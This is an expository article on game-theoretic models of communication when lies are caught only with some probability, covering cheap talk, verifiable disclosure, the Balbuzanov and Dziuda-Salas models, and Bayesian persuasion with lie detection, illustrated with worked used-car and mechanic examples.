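# Communication when lies are detected only with some probability

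## Senders, receivers and detectors that sometimes work

Game theorists treat lie detection as part of a wider problem, communication between people whose interests differ. The speaker knows something the listener needs to make a decision, and the listener can catch some false statements but not all. For example, fact-checkers expose some of a politician's false claims, an inspection before a sale finds some of the faults the owner denied, and evidence in court sometimes contradicts a witness. Game theorists ask whether speakers lie less when detection improves and whether listeners end up knowing more, and answering one question does not settle the other.

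The basic model is what economists call a sender-receiver game. In a used-car sale, for example, the owner (the sender) knows whether the gearbox is sound (the state), but the buyer (the receiver) does not. The owner makes a statement about the gearbox (the message). The buyer hears it, forms a belief about the gearbox's condition and decides what to pay (the action). Both of them care about that action.

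Suppose that 40 of every 100 such cars have a sound gearbox. Suppose also that owners of sound cars always say "the gearbox is sound", while owners of faulty cars say the same half the time and admit the fault otherwise. Then 70 owners in 100 claim a sound gearbox, 40 of them truthfully and 30 falsely. A buyer who knows these habits and hears the claim should raise the estimated chance of a sound gearbox from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%. In this calculation, called Bayesian updating, the buyer weighs the message by how often each kind of owner sends it.

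An equilibrium is a pair of habits that neither side wants to change. The sender chooses the best messages given how the receiver reacts, the receiver chooses the best actions given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's actual habits by Bayes's rule. The habits in the last paragraph are not an equilibrium. If the claim raises the price, no owner of a faulty car gains by admitting the fault, so all 100 owners claim a sound gearbox and the buyer's estimate returns to 40%.

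### Talk that nobody can check

The owner in this story is engaged in cheap talk, meaning he can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it. His claims about the gearbox convey no information, because he wants a high price whatever its state. When the two sides' interests partly overlap, some information gets through. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what form that information takes.

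Suppose the buyer hires a mechanic, who learns how much repair the car needs on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The buyer wants to pay for exactly the work needed. The mechanic earns a little on each job and would like to do 0.1 more than that. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the work done and the work they wanted. If the buyer took figures at face value, a mechanic who found 0.3 would report 0.4. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1 from every figure, the mechanic would start adding 0.2, so exact figures can't remain reliable.

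The mechanic can convey some information with rough words. Suppose "minor" means anything below 0.3 and "major" anything above. A buyer who hears "minor" orders 0.15 of work, the middle of that range, and a buyer who hears "major" orders 0.65. A mechanic who finds exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders, and so is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.3 the mechanic prefers the smaller order and above it the larger one, so the mechanic has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.1, the mechanic can credibly use at most two words. With a bias of 0.02 the limit is five, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the mechanic can convey nothing.

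Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some incorrect statements in their proof, but the theorem stands. Under further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best for both sides, judged before the sender learns the state, and the receiver does better as their preferences move closer together.

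This vagueness hurts the sender too. In the example, the buyer's orders are right on average, so the mechanic still gets 0.1 less work than hoped for and also suffers from the buyer's errors. Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that in a broad class of these games, a sender who could not lie would expect to do better than in any equilibrium of cheap talk. So even a biased sender has some reason to want a working lie detector, at least before learning what there is to hide.

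### Facts that a sender can hide but not misstate

The opposite extreme is verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may withhold facts but cannot state false ones. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers claims that anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A seller is willing to guarantee such a claim if it is true, and buyers treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

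Owners of bad cars can't pass for average by keeping quiet. To see why, suppose cars come in five equally common grades, and buyers pay a price, in thousands of dollars, equal to the average grade they expect.

1. If every owner stays silent, buyers expect a grade of 3 and pay $3,000. Owners of grades 4 and 5 do better by proving their grade.
2. Silence now comes only from grades 1, 2 and 3, so buyers pay $2,000 for a silent owner's car. The owner of a grade 3 car speaks up.
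3. That leaves grades 1 and 2, and a price of $1,500. The owner of a grade 2 car speaks up.
4. Only grade 1 remains silent, and buyers know it.

Economists call this unravelling, and it ends in full revelation, where the receiver learns the state exactly. The seller can't prevent this by being vague. In Grossman's example, a box of apples is labelled "at least six". A rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven.

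Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose reports can be as vague as he likes but never false, with a shorter proof than the staircase argument above. Every salesman can prove his exact data, so none has to accept a buyer thinking worse of his product than the data warrant. But a rational buyer's beliefs must be right on average, so if no product gets too little credit, none gets too much either. In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

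The unravelling result requires a ban on lying, but Milgrom notes that the buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding information. If the seller might not know the state of the gearbox, the buyer can no longer assume that silence means the worst. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* starts from this failure of unravelling and studies receivers who are unsure what the sender knows.

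### A detector is not a ban on lying

Suppose next that the owner may say anything, and that the buyer has a detector that catches every lie. This is close to verifiable disclosure, but with three or more possible states, a flag rules out the owner's claim without revealing the truth. If the owner of a grade 2 car says "grade 5", the detector flags the lie, and the buyer learns only that the car is a 1, 2, 3 or 4. The difference disappears when there are only two states, since a gearbox that is not sound must be faulty.

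Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, distinguish lie detection from state detection. A state detector reveals the truth whatever the sender said, as a full inspection of a car would. What a buyer learns from a lie detector depends on which lie the car's owner tells and which other owners tell it. If owners of cars graded 1 to 4 all say "grade 5", detecting the lie doesn't show the buyer which of those four grades the car has.

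With a perfect detector, as with disclosure, an honest owner can prove an exact claim, because the detector would flag it if it were false. Unravelling can start from there, provided buyers are as suspicious of flagged owners as Grossman's buyers are of silent ones. If the detector misses some lies, the absence of a flag no longer proves that a claim is true, so unravelling can't start this way.

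### Why words need fixed meanings

A cheap-talk game contains nothing for a lie detector to detect. In any equilibrium, owners who say "sound" could say "faulty" instead, and vice versa, with buyers reading the words accordingly. Sobel proves that the result is also an equilibrium, with the same actions in the same states. If a message means only what it leads the receiver to believe, the words have no content of their own to be false. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives the example of a child learning a language who hears someone say "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. The speaker could be lying one time in five, or "dog" could mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", and the pattern of use alone can't settle which.

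So a model with a detector has to take the meanings of messages as given. Sobel assumes a common language in which each message stands for a set of possible states. A message is true if the set contains the actual state, and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. "The car is grade 2 or better" is true of a grade 4 car but is not the whole truth. These definitions don't depend on what the sender intends or what the receiver concludes. Min and Ederer also use literal meanings, partly because fact-checkers examine the text of a statement rather than what listeners take it to imply.

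Sobel's definition also assumes that the sender knows the state, so a statement is false exactly when the sender believes it to be false. When speakers can be mistaken, whether people call a statement a lie tends to depend more on what the speaker believes than on whether the statement is false. In an experiment that Sobel cites, Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker thought the statement false.

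Unlike lying, deception depends on the listener in Sobel's account. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. (Formally, the beliefs it produces must be a blend of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that give the true state zero probability.) Either lying or deception can therefore occur without the other. If every owner understates a car's mileage by 10,000 and every buyer adds the 10,000 back, every owner lies but no buyer is worse informed. Sobel mentions such puffery in sales talk and letters of recommendation. An owner who truthfully says that the car passed its last inspection but omits a later crash may deceive the buyer without lying.

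A lie detector responds to lying, not to deception. It would flag the understated mileage, which fools nobody, and pass the remark about the inspection. It also means that "sound" and "faulty" can no longer be swapped freely, because they can now be flagged in different states. This gives the sender a reason to care about word choice that is absent in pure cheap talk.

### What an unflagged claim is worth

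A simple detector has a detection rate, q, which is the probability that it flags a lie, and a false alarm rate, r, which is the probability that it flags a true statement. Min and Ederer's main model sets r to zero, so a flag proves that the statement is a lie. A statement that isn't flagged is more likely to be true, but how much more likely depends on q and on how often people lie.

With their original habits, the 100 owners make 40 truthful claims of a sound gearbox, 30 false ones and 30 admissions. If the buyer has a detector with q = 0.5 and r = 0, it flags 15 of the 30 lies and none of the true claims. Of the 55 unflagged claims, 40 are true, so the chance that an unflagged claim is true rises from 57% to about 73%. With q = 0.9, the detector would miss only three lies, and the chance would be 93%.

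The same calculation is easier to carry around in odds. Without a detector, the odds that a claim of soundness is true are 40 to 30. The absence of a flag multiplies those odds by

(1 − r) / (1 − q),

which is the chance that a true claim escapes a flag divided by the chance that a lie does. For q = 0.5 and r = 0 the factor is 2, and the odds become 80 to 30, which is the 73% again. If the detector also flagged one true claim in ten, the factor would drop to 1.8 and the credibility of an unflagged claim to about 71%. A flag would lose its force as well: of the 19 claims it now marked, four would be true.

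All of this assumes that the owners don't change their behavior, but they have a reason to. In this example, an owner whose lie is detected faces no penalty. The buyer just learns that the gearbox is faulty, as an admission would have revealed. Lying therefore leaves the owner no worse off than admitting the fault, and it might work. If all 60 owners of faulty cars claim a sound gearbox, a detector with q = 0.5 and no false alarms flags 30 of them. The other 30 join the 40 honest owners, so an unflagged claim is true 40 times in 70, or 57%. The buyer can identify 30 faulty cars. Both figures are the same as before the buyer had a detector, when half of the owners of faulty cars admitted the fault.

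The detector's value depends on what the owners were doing without it. If half of them were already admitting their faults, the buyer has gained nothing. But under cheap talk, as in the gearbox example at the start, none of them would have admitted anything, and the buyer would have stayed at 40% for every car. Compared with that, the same detector with the same amount of lying is a clear improvement.

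## A sender who partly shares the receiver's aims

The car owner at the end of the last section could lie freely because a flag revealed no more than an admission would have. The mechanic's findings, however, fall on a scale from 0 to 1, so a buyer who catches him in a false figure still has to guess the true one. Balbuzanov (2019) showed in *Lies and consequences* that this guess can deter lying as a fine would. In his model, a detector that misses most lies can still make the mechanic report every figure exactly.

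The model is Crawford and Sobel's with a detector added. The car needs an amount t of work. The buyer wants to order t and the mechanic wants t + b, with squared losses as before. The mechanic names a figure m, which means "the car needs m". The detector flags a lie with probability q and never flags a true statement. Both sides know q, and the mechanic faces no penalty for being flagged.

### What a flag does to the liar

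Suppose the mechanic's bias is 0.1 and the detector flags a lie with probability q = 0.5. The buyer believes any figure that arrives without a flag, but if she sees a flag, she concludes that the car needs a complete overhaul and orders 1. A mechanic who finds 0.3 would like an order of 0.4. If he reports 0.3, he gets an order of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1², or 0.01. If he reports 0.4, he gets the order he wants half the time. The other half of the time, the order is 0.6 more than he wants, and his loss is 0.6², or 0.36. His expected loss from lying is therefore 0.18, which is eighteen times the loss from honesty.

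After a false claim of 0.5 or more, the buyer orders nothing. In both cases the buyer picks the order furthest from the claim. Balbuzanov's own example is a lawyer deciding how much to rely on an eyewitness. If the lawyer catches the witness pretending to know little, he puts her on the stand and highlights her testimony. If he catches her pretending to know a lot, he plays her testimony down or doesn't call her at all.

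This works only because the flag doesn't tell the buyer the true figure. If it did, the buyer would order that amount, and a mechanic caught lying would get the same order as if he had been honest, so he would always lie. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, make the same point about a receiver who pays for inspections. In their model, the receiver does better with an inspection that only tests the claim than with one that costs the same and reveals the truth. In both models the cost of lying comes from the receiver's response, whereas Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes such a cost from the start.

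### How often the detector has to work

A mechanic who falsely says m is taking a gamble. The buyer orders m with probability 1 − q and the punishing amount, Y, with probability q. The average order is qY + (1 − q)m. The gamble appeals most to a mechanic who wants exactly that average, and his expected loss is then the variance of the gamble. So the best payoff that anyone can get from this lie is

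−q(1 − q)(Y − m)².

Honesty pays −b² whatever the state. Nobody lies, then, if q(1 − q)(Y − m)² is at least b² for every possible claim m.

The hardest claim to punish is 0.5, because no order is more than 0.5 away from it. Putting that distance into the condition gives

q(1 − q) ≥ 4b².

With a bias of 0.1, the smallest q that satisfies this is about 0.042, so catching one lie in twenty is enough but catching one in twenty-five is too few. Suppose q = 0.04 and the buyer orders nothing after detecting a false claim of 0.5. A mechanic who found 0.38 then gains by claiming 0.5. He wants 0.48 and gets 0.5 unless the lie is detected, so his expected loss is 0.0096, compared with 0.01 if he tells the truth.

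The table gives the range of q that supports full revelation for several biases, along with the number of words that the mechanic could credibly use with no detector at all. (The upper limits come from a second condition, explained below.)

| Bias b | Most words without a detector | Lowest q for full revelation | Highest q below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.9996 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.997 |
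| 0.10 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.984 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With a bias above 0.25, no imperfect detector supports full revelation. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and consider the false claim "0.5". If the buyer responds to a flag by ordering 0.6 or less, a mechanic who found nothing wrong gains from the lie. He wants an order of 0.3, and honesty gets him 0, which is 0.3 away. A flagged lie leaves him no further away than that, and a missed lie leaves him only 0.2 away. If the buyer orders more than 0.6, a mechanic who found 0.6 less than that order gains in the same way, so some mechanic wants to lie whatever the buyer does. The sender in Min and Ederer, who wants the same action in every state, never reveals everything either.

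Balbuzanov proves that full revelation is possible around q = 0.5 for a wide class of loss functions, not just squared losses, as long as the bias is below 0.25. He also extends the result to a bias that varies with the state.

### Lies that aim for a flag

The condition q(1 − q) ≥ 4b² also fails when q is too high. For a bias of 0.1 it would set the upper limit at 0.958, but the buyer can do slightly better by changing the punishments. The variance formula assumes that some mechanic wants exactly the average of the gamble, and no mechanic wants less than b. When q is high and the buyer orders nothing after a flag, the average can fall below b, and the lie is then worse for everyone than the formula implies. This lets the buyer order nothing after any false claim of 2b or more and keep the full order of 1 for claims below 2b. Those low claims now set the limit. They are at least 1 − 2b away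 from their punishment, so the condition becomes

q(1 − q)(1 − 2b)² ≥ b²,

which holds up to q = 0.984 for a bias of 0.1.

To see what goes wrong above that, take q = 0.99 and a mechanic who found nothing wrong but would like an order of 0.1. If the buyer orders nothing after a flag, the mechanic can claim 0.1 at no risk, since at worst he gets the same order as if he had been honest. So the buyer has to respond to a flagged claim of 0.1 with a large order, say 1. But a mechanic who found 0.9 wants exactly 1, and he usually gets it if he claims 0.1 and is flagged. The detector misses his lie one time in a hundred, leaving him with a loss of 0.81, so his expected loss is 0.0081, compared with 0.01 if he is honest. A different punishment doesn't help, because any order above 0.1 is the ideal order of some mechanic, who will lie to get it.

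When q is exactly 1, a mechanic who falsely claims 0.1 is always caught, and the buyer can order nothing after every flag. Full revelation is again an equilibrium outcome, and Balbuzanov shows that it is the only one. With a bias of 0.1, the buyer can learn everything at q = 0.5 and at q = 1, but not at q = 0.99, so the buyer's best equilibrium payoff does not always rise with the detection rate.

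The loss is tiny in this example, though. Balbuzanov notes another equilibrium, in which mechanics above some threshold T report exactly and all those below it send the same message. Suppose that everyone below T says "0", that the buyer answers "0" with an order of T/2, and that the buyer orders nothing after a flag on any other claim or after an unflagged claim between 0 and T. The mechanic just below T has the strongest temptation to break away and claim the amount he wants. He stays with the group if

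T/2 + b ≤ √q (T + b).

The left side is how far the group's order falls short of the order he wants, and the right side is the square root of his expected squared loss from lying. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.99, a T of about 0.001 is enough, so the buyer learns every figure except those in the lowest thousandth of the scale. As q approaches 1, T can shrink to zero. A buyer facing a bias of 0.1 has little reason to refuse a better detector.

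### Vague statements

Balbuzanov's second remedy changes the language instead of the detector, by letting the mechanic state a range, which counts as true if it contains the actual figure. A mechanic who found 0.1 says "between 0.1 and 0.95", and the buyer orders 0.1. As with Grossman's box of apples, the buyer takes the lowest figure the statement allows.

The mechanic who found 0.9 can no longer use a low claim to trigger a flag. "Between 0.1 and 0.95" is true of his car, so the detector stays silent and the buyer orders 0.1, far less than he wants. The statement is false for mechanics who found less than 0.1, but a flag would lead the buyer to order 0.95, far more than they want. It is also false for mechanics who found more than 0.95, but they prefer the order they would get by being honest to either 0.1 or 0.95. The range stops short of 1 so that a buyer who sees a flag can suspect a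 mechanic with a very high figure. If the range starts above 2b, the buyer orders nothing after a flag.

With this language, full revelation is possible whenever q is at least 0.5, if the bias is below 0.25. With squared losses, the range extends down to the same lower limit as before, so a bias of 0.1 allows full revelation for any q from 0.042 to 1. The mechanic's freedom to be vague helps the buyer here. But Min and Ederer find that a richer set of messages makes the detector useless when the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance.

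### Whether to expect honesty

These results show that honesty can be an equilibrium, but they don't establish that people will play it. The equilibrium from the last section, with its rough "minor" and "major" reports, still exists at every q below 1. Mechanics who find less than 0.3 can all say "0" and the rest can all say "1". Nearly all of them are lying, and the detector flags a share q of them. The buyer already expects these lies, so the buyer ignores the flags and orders 0.15 or 0.65 as before. Min and Ederer point out that having so many equilibria makes it hard to say how communication changes as detection improves, and that Balbuzanov studies only the conditions under which full revelation can exist.

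Balbuzanov suggests that the two sides might settle on honesty because the mechanic also prefers it before he sees the car. With a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is about 0.041 in the two-word equilibrium and 0.01 under full revelation. Balbuzanov proves that the sender never expects to do better in an equilibrium where several types share a message than under full revelation, provided that the types sharing each message form an unbroken interval and that either the states are equally likely or the receiver's losses are quadratic.

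Full revelation also passes announcement-proofness, a test that game theorists apply to cheap talk. Suppose a group of mechanics departed from the usual language and announced, "We are the ones who found between 0.2 and 0.4." The buyer should believe them if everyone in the group gains from the announcement and nobody outside it would want to make it. But if the buyer orders a single amount for the whole group, some member found more than that amount. He already gets less work than he wants under full revelation, and the announcement would get him even less. If the announcement separates the members completely, each gets the same order as before, so nobody gains.

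Another objection is that a mechanic might lie obviously on purpose. If the buyer orders 1 after catching a false low claim, a mechanic who found 0.9 would benefit from lying so clumsily that even a poor detector is sure to catch him. Balbuzanov replies that the buyer may be able to tell such a lie from one meant to succeed, because an obvious lie might contradict facts that everybody knows, or the liar might feign exaggerated nervousness. The buyer can then order nothing after an obvious lie, so that no mechanic does better by telling one than by being honest. This reply is convincing for claims that contradict known facts, but weaker for feigned nervousness, since the buyer then has to detect the pretence as well as the lie.

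The buyer's suspicions after a flag are harder to defend. Nobody lies in the honest equilibrium, so Bayes's rule doesn't determine what the buyer should believe after a flag, and the proofs use whatever belief best deters lying. After a false "0.1" is flagged, the buyer suspects a mechanic whose car needs a complete overhaul. That mechanic had no motive to lie, because an undetected lie would get him an order of 0.1 when he wanted 1.1.

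Suppose instead that the buyer suspects only mechanics who could have gained from the lie. With a bias of 0.1 and q = 0.5, falsely claiming 0.1 could benefit only mechanics who found less than about 0.14, so the buyer orders at most 0.14 after a flag. Full revelation then fails, because a mechanic who found nothing wrong gains by claiming 0.1. He gets his ideal order half the time and something within 0.1 of it otherwise. The vague statements above have the same weakness, since they also rely on a large order after a low claim.

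The problem arises only with small claims. When a claim of 0.2 or more is found to be false, the buyer can suspect that the mechanic inflated his figure by 0.2, a lie with an obvious motive, and order 0.2 less than the claim. At q = 0.5, that cut is just large enough to deter everyone from lying. When the claim is below 0.2, the buyer cannot cut the order by that much.

A small fine would solve this problem. Balbuzanov shows that if a flag costs the sender an extra amount ε, full revelation is possible whenever

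q ≥ b² / (b² + ε).

The buyer can then order nothing after a flag, because the fine makes even a false "0.1" too risky for a mechanic who found nothing wrong. With a bias of 0.1 and q = 0.5, the fine has to be 0.01, equal to his loss from being honest. At q = 0.99, a fine of about 0.0001 is enough, so the fine also closes the gap just below perfect detection.

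## A sender who always wants a higher rating

The mechanic in the last section wanted only a little more work than the car needed, so the buyer could punish a lie by ordering either too much work or too little. But an owner selling the car wants the highest price he can get, whatever its condition, so the buyer can punish him only by paying less. Dziuda and Salas (2018) study this kind of sender in *Communication with Detectable Deceit*. Their detector works like the one in the last section, and the sender can't commit in advance to a way of reporting.

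Suppose a car's condition runs from 0 (scrap) to 1 (perfect), and the buyer pays a price equal to the condition she expects. If she believed every unflagged claim, the owner of a scrap car would get nothing by being honest. If he claimed it was perfect, he would get a price of 1 whenever the detector missed the lie. If the lie were flagged, he would be no worse off than if he had been honest. Full revelation is therefore impossible at any q below 1. Min and Ederer attribute this to the two sides having no common interest.

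### Why the middle stays honest

In Dziuda and Salas's equilibrium, the owners of the worst cars lie and everyone else tells the truth. Sadakane and Tam describe it using two cutoffs, here called L and H. Owners of cars below L claim a condition above H. Owners of cars between L and H state the true condition, and the buyer believes them. Owners of cars above H also tell the truth, but the buyer can't distinguish them from liars who escaped detection, so she pays H for any unflagged claim above H.

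An owner in the middle could also claim an excellent car, and he would get H if the lie succeeded. But if the detector flagged it, the buyer would take him for one of the usual liars and pay the price of a car below L. He can avoid that risk by telling the truth, because the detector never flags a true claim. The owner of a scrap car risks nothing by lying, because a buyer who catches him still pays the price of the average liar's car, which is better than his.

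No owner lies by claiming that their car is of middling quality, because that lie is as likely to be detected as a bolder one and earns less. Shaver (2025) points out in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* that this depends on the detector checking every claim automatically. If buyers had to pay for each check, they would never check a claim that only honest owners made, so liars would start making it.

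Shaver's own model has a sender with the same motive, and he applies it to politicians who want to avoid blame. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US Vice President Mike Pence attributed rising case numbers to increased testing. A *New York Times* fact-checker judged the statement false, but voters couldn't tell from that verdict how responsible the administration was for the rise. A voter who learns only that a politician lied has to guess how bad the truth is, as the buyer does after a flag.

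Dziuda and Salas describe a detected lie as a message that appears inconsistent. According to Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences*, an early draft of their paper included a model of storytelling in which liars contradict themselves because their memory is limited. Min and Ederer and Shaver still cited Dziuda and Salas's 2018 manuscript in 2025.

The pattern is different when lying itself is costly. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most senders inflate their claims, including those with good news, because a sender who didn't would look worse than he is. Sadakane and Tam note that the receiver in such a model doesn't mistake a liar for the type he claims to be. In Dziuda and Salas's equilibrium, by contrast, a liar succeeds only because the buyer can't tell him from an honest owner.

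### A worked example

This example applies the equilibrium to cars whose condition is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its numbers are a new calculation, not Dziuda and Salas's own. The example also assumes, as Shaver's model does, that a liar's choice among the high claims doesn't depend on the condition of his car. The buyer then learns nothing from which lie she catches, so after every flag she pays L/2, the average condition of the liars' cars.

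Two conditions determine the cutoffs. The first is that an owner exactly at L must be indifferent between honesty, which earns him L, and a lie:

L = q(L/2) + (1 − q)H.

The second is that every unflagged claim above H must be worth H to the buyer. If one such claim earned more than another, all the liars would switch to it. So the amount by which the undetected liars' cars fall short of H must equal the amount by which the honest owners' cars exceed it:

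(1 − q)L(H − L/2) = (1 − H)²/2.

Together these give

L = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q) and H = 1 − L.

With q = 0.5, L is 0.4 and H is 0.6. Of 100 owners, 40 lie, 20 truthfully claim a middling car and 40 truthfully claim an excellent one. The detector flags 20 of the liars, and the buyer pays each of them 0.2. The buyer can't tell the other 20 liars from the 40 honest owners of excellent cars. The liars' cars are worth 0.2 on average and the excellent cars 0.8, so the buyer pays each of these 60 owners the overall average, 0.6.

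An owner who lies gets 0.6 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.4, so lying is better than telling the truth if the car is a 0.3 but worse if it is a 0.5.

The liars can't all claim a perfect car, because the buyer would then pay less for that claim than for a more modest one. They have to spread their claims out, with more lies toward the top of the scale. There is one liar for every honest owner at a claim of 0.8, and there are two at a claim of 1. The detector catches half of them, which leaves one undetected liar for each honest owner claiming a perfect car. The buyer therefore pays 0.6 for that claim, the average of the liar's 0.2 and the honest owner's 1. The owner of a perfect car is paid 0.4 less than it is worth, while the owner of a 0.6 car loses nothing.

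The buyer's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the price she pays and the car's true condition, is about 0.059, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing.

### What changes as detection improves

The formulas give the following results for other detection rates.

| Detection rate q | Liars per 100 owners | Lies flagged per 100 owners | Highest price, H | Buyer's mean squared error |
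|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 49 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.059 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |

Better detection reduces lying here, whereas Min and Ederer find that it increases lying when the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance. The reduction is slow at first because a better detector also makes a successful lie more valuable. With almost no detection, a successful lie earns 0.5. When q is 0.5, the detector flags some of the liars, so the buyer pays 0.6 for an unflagged claim that a car is excellent. At that price, 40% of owners lie, compared with a third if the price had stayed at 0.5.

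The number of lies the detector exposes is a poor measure of how much lying there is. The detector flags 20 lies per 100 owners at both q = 0.5 and q = 0.8, although the number of liars falls from 40 to 25. Exposed lies increase until q reaches two-thirds, even though lying decreases throughout.

Better detection helps owners of good cars and hurts owners of bad ones. Before the detector runs, an owner whose car is worth less than L can expect a price of L, an owner whose car is worth between L and H can expect exactly what it is worth, and an owner whose car is worth more than H can expect H. As q rises, L falls and H rises. The average price stays at 0.5, because the buyer's estimates are right on average. So an owner who hasn't yet learned his car's condition has no reason to want a better detector, unlike the mechanic, who was hurt by the buyer's errors.

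A buyer can also be better informed when owners lie more. Suppose that instead of a lie detector she had an inspection that revealed the condition of half of all cars, whatever their owners said. She would learn nothing from the owners' claims, because every owner would make whichever claim earned the most when the inspection didn't reveal the car's condition. They might all claim that their cars were perfect, for example. Yet her mean squared error would be half of 0.083, or about 0.042, which is lower than the 0.059 she gets from a lie detector with q = 0.5.

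The lie detector is better than the inspection only when q is above about 0.94. At q = 0.99, the inspection leaves her knowing nothing about one car in a hundred, for an error of about 0.0008. The lie detector deters nearly everyone from lying at that q, and her error is 0.0002. Sadakane and Tam rank the lie detector above inspection even for less reliable checks, but their receiver decides after hearing each claim whether to pay for a test.

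### Claims that nobody makes

In the example with q = 0.5, no owner ever claims a condition of 0.3, and no owner falsely claims 0.5. Bayes's rule therefore doesn't determine what the buyer should believe if she hears an unflagged "0.3" or sees a flag on "0.5". For the equilibrium to hold, she must pay no more than 0.4 in the first case and no more than 0.3 in the second. She stays within both limits if she believes the unflagged claim and treats the flagged one like any other lie.

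These beliefs seem reasonable, but other beliefs support other equilibria. Min and Ederer report that Dziuda and Salas need two assumptions about beliefs after unexpected messages, along with a special environment, to ensure that only one informative equilibrium exists.

Without such assumptions, the detector may be useless. Suppose every owner claims a perfect car and the buyer always pays 0.5. Almost every claim is false, so she learns nothing about the car from a flag, as in the mechanics' two-word equilibrium. The owner of a 0.8 car could say so without risking a flag. But if the buyer assumes that an unflagged "0.8" comes from an undetected liar with a scrap car, she would pay him nothing, so he claims a perfect car too. This is an equilibrium at every q below 1.

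This result requires many possible states. In the gearbox example from the first section, if every owner says "sound", the detector can flag only the faulty cars, so a flag always conveys something. In the 2022 version of their paper, which has two states, Min and Ederer write that the receiver is always strictly better off with a higher q when the sender has no commitment.

Shaver rules out the useless equilibrium in his model by assuming that the receiver believes any unexpected message. He justifies this by supposing a tiny chance that the sender accidentally tells the truth. If the buyer believes an unexpected "0.8", the owner of a 0.8 car gains by being honest, so it is no longer an equilibrium for every owner to claim a perfect car.

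Whether the buyer should be so trusting depends on how often the detector catches lies. Suppose that she pays 0.8 for an unflagged "0.8" and nothing if the detector flags it. At a detection rate of q = 0.1, an owner who falsely claimed 0.8 would earn 0.72 on average, compared with the 0.5 he gets by claiming a perfect car. Every owner would want to make the claim, so she should not believe it. At q = 0.5, the lie would earn only 0.4 on average, and only an owner telling the truth would gain from the claim. With a detection rate of 0.5 or more, no owner would gain by switching from the common practice to a false, unexpected claim, however high. The informative equilibrium is therefore easier to defend when the detector is good than when it catches one lie in ten.

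## A sender who commits to a reporting policy in advance

The mechanic and the owners in the last two sections decided what to say after seeing the car. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses a reporting policy before learning the state and can't depart from it afterwards, which economists call commitment. Min and Ederer added a lie detector to this model and found that the sender lies more as detection improves, whereas Dziuda and Salas's owners lie less.

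Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If she hears nothing from the prosecutor, she acquits everyone. If his investigations always uncover the truth, she convicts 30.

The law makes the prosecutor report whatever his investigation finds, but he can do better by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call. His best design incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, but an incriminating report still means an even chance of guilt, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100 although she knows that 70 are innocent. If the prosecutor incriminated one more innocent defendant, she would stop convicting anyone.

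The judge gains nothing from these reports. She is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gains only because he is committed. If he could choose the result after learning the truth, he would report that every defendant was guilty, and the judge would ignore him.

### Why more detection brings more lying

In Min and Ederer's main numerical example, put in terms of cars, a dealer has 90 cars, 30 of which have a sound gearbox. The price is fixed, and buyers take a car only if they think its gearbox is at least 50% likely to be sound. The dealer wants to sell every car. Before seeing the cars, he publishes a rule for labelling them "sound" or "faulty", and an auditor makes sure he follows it.

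Without a detector, the dealer follows the prosecutor's strategy. He labels all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 60 faulty ones "sound", and sells those 60 cars. Suppose the buyers then get a detector with q = 0.25 and no false alarms. If the dealer kept his old rule, an unflagged "sound" label would be right 57% of the time, which is more than buyers require. So he lies about 40 faulty cars instead. The detector flags 10 of these lies and misses 30, and he still sells 60 cars.

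The buyers are no better informed either. Without the detector, the dealer admits that 30 cars are faulty, and the buyers give each of the others an even chance of being faulty. With the detector, the dealer admits to 20 faulty cars and the flags expose another 10. Each of the remaining 60 still has an even chance of being faulty.

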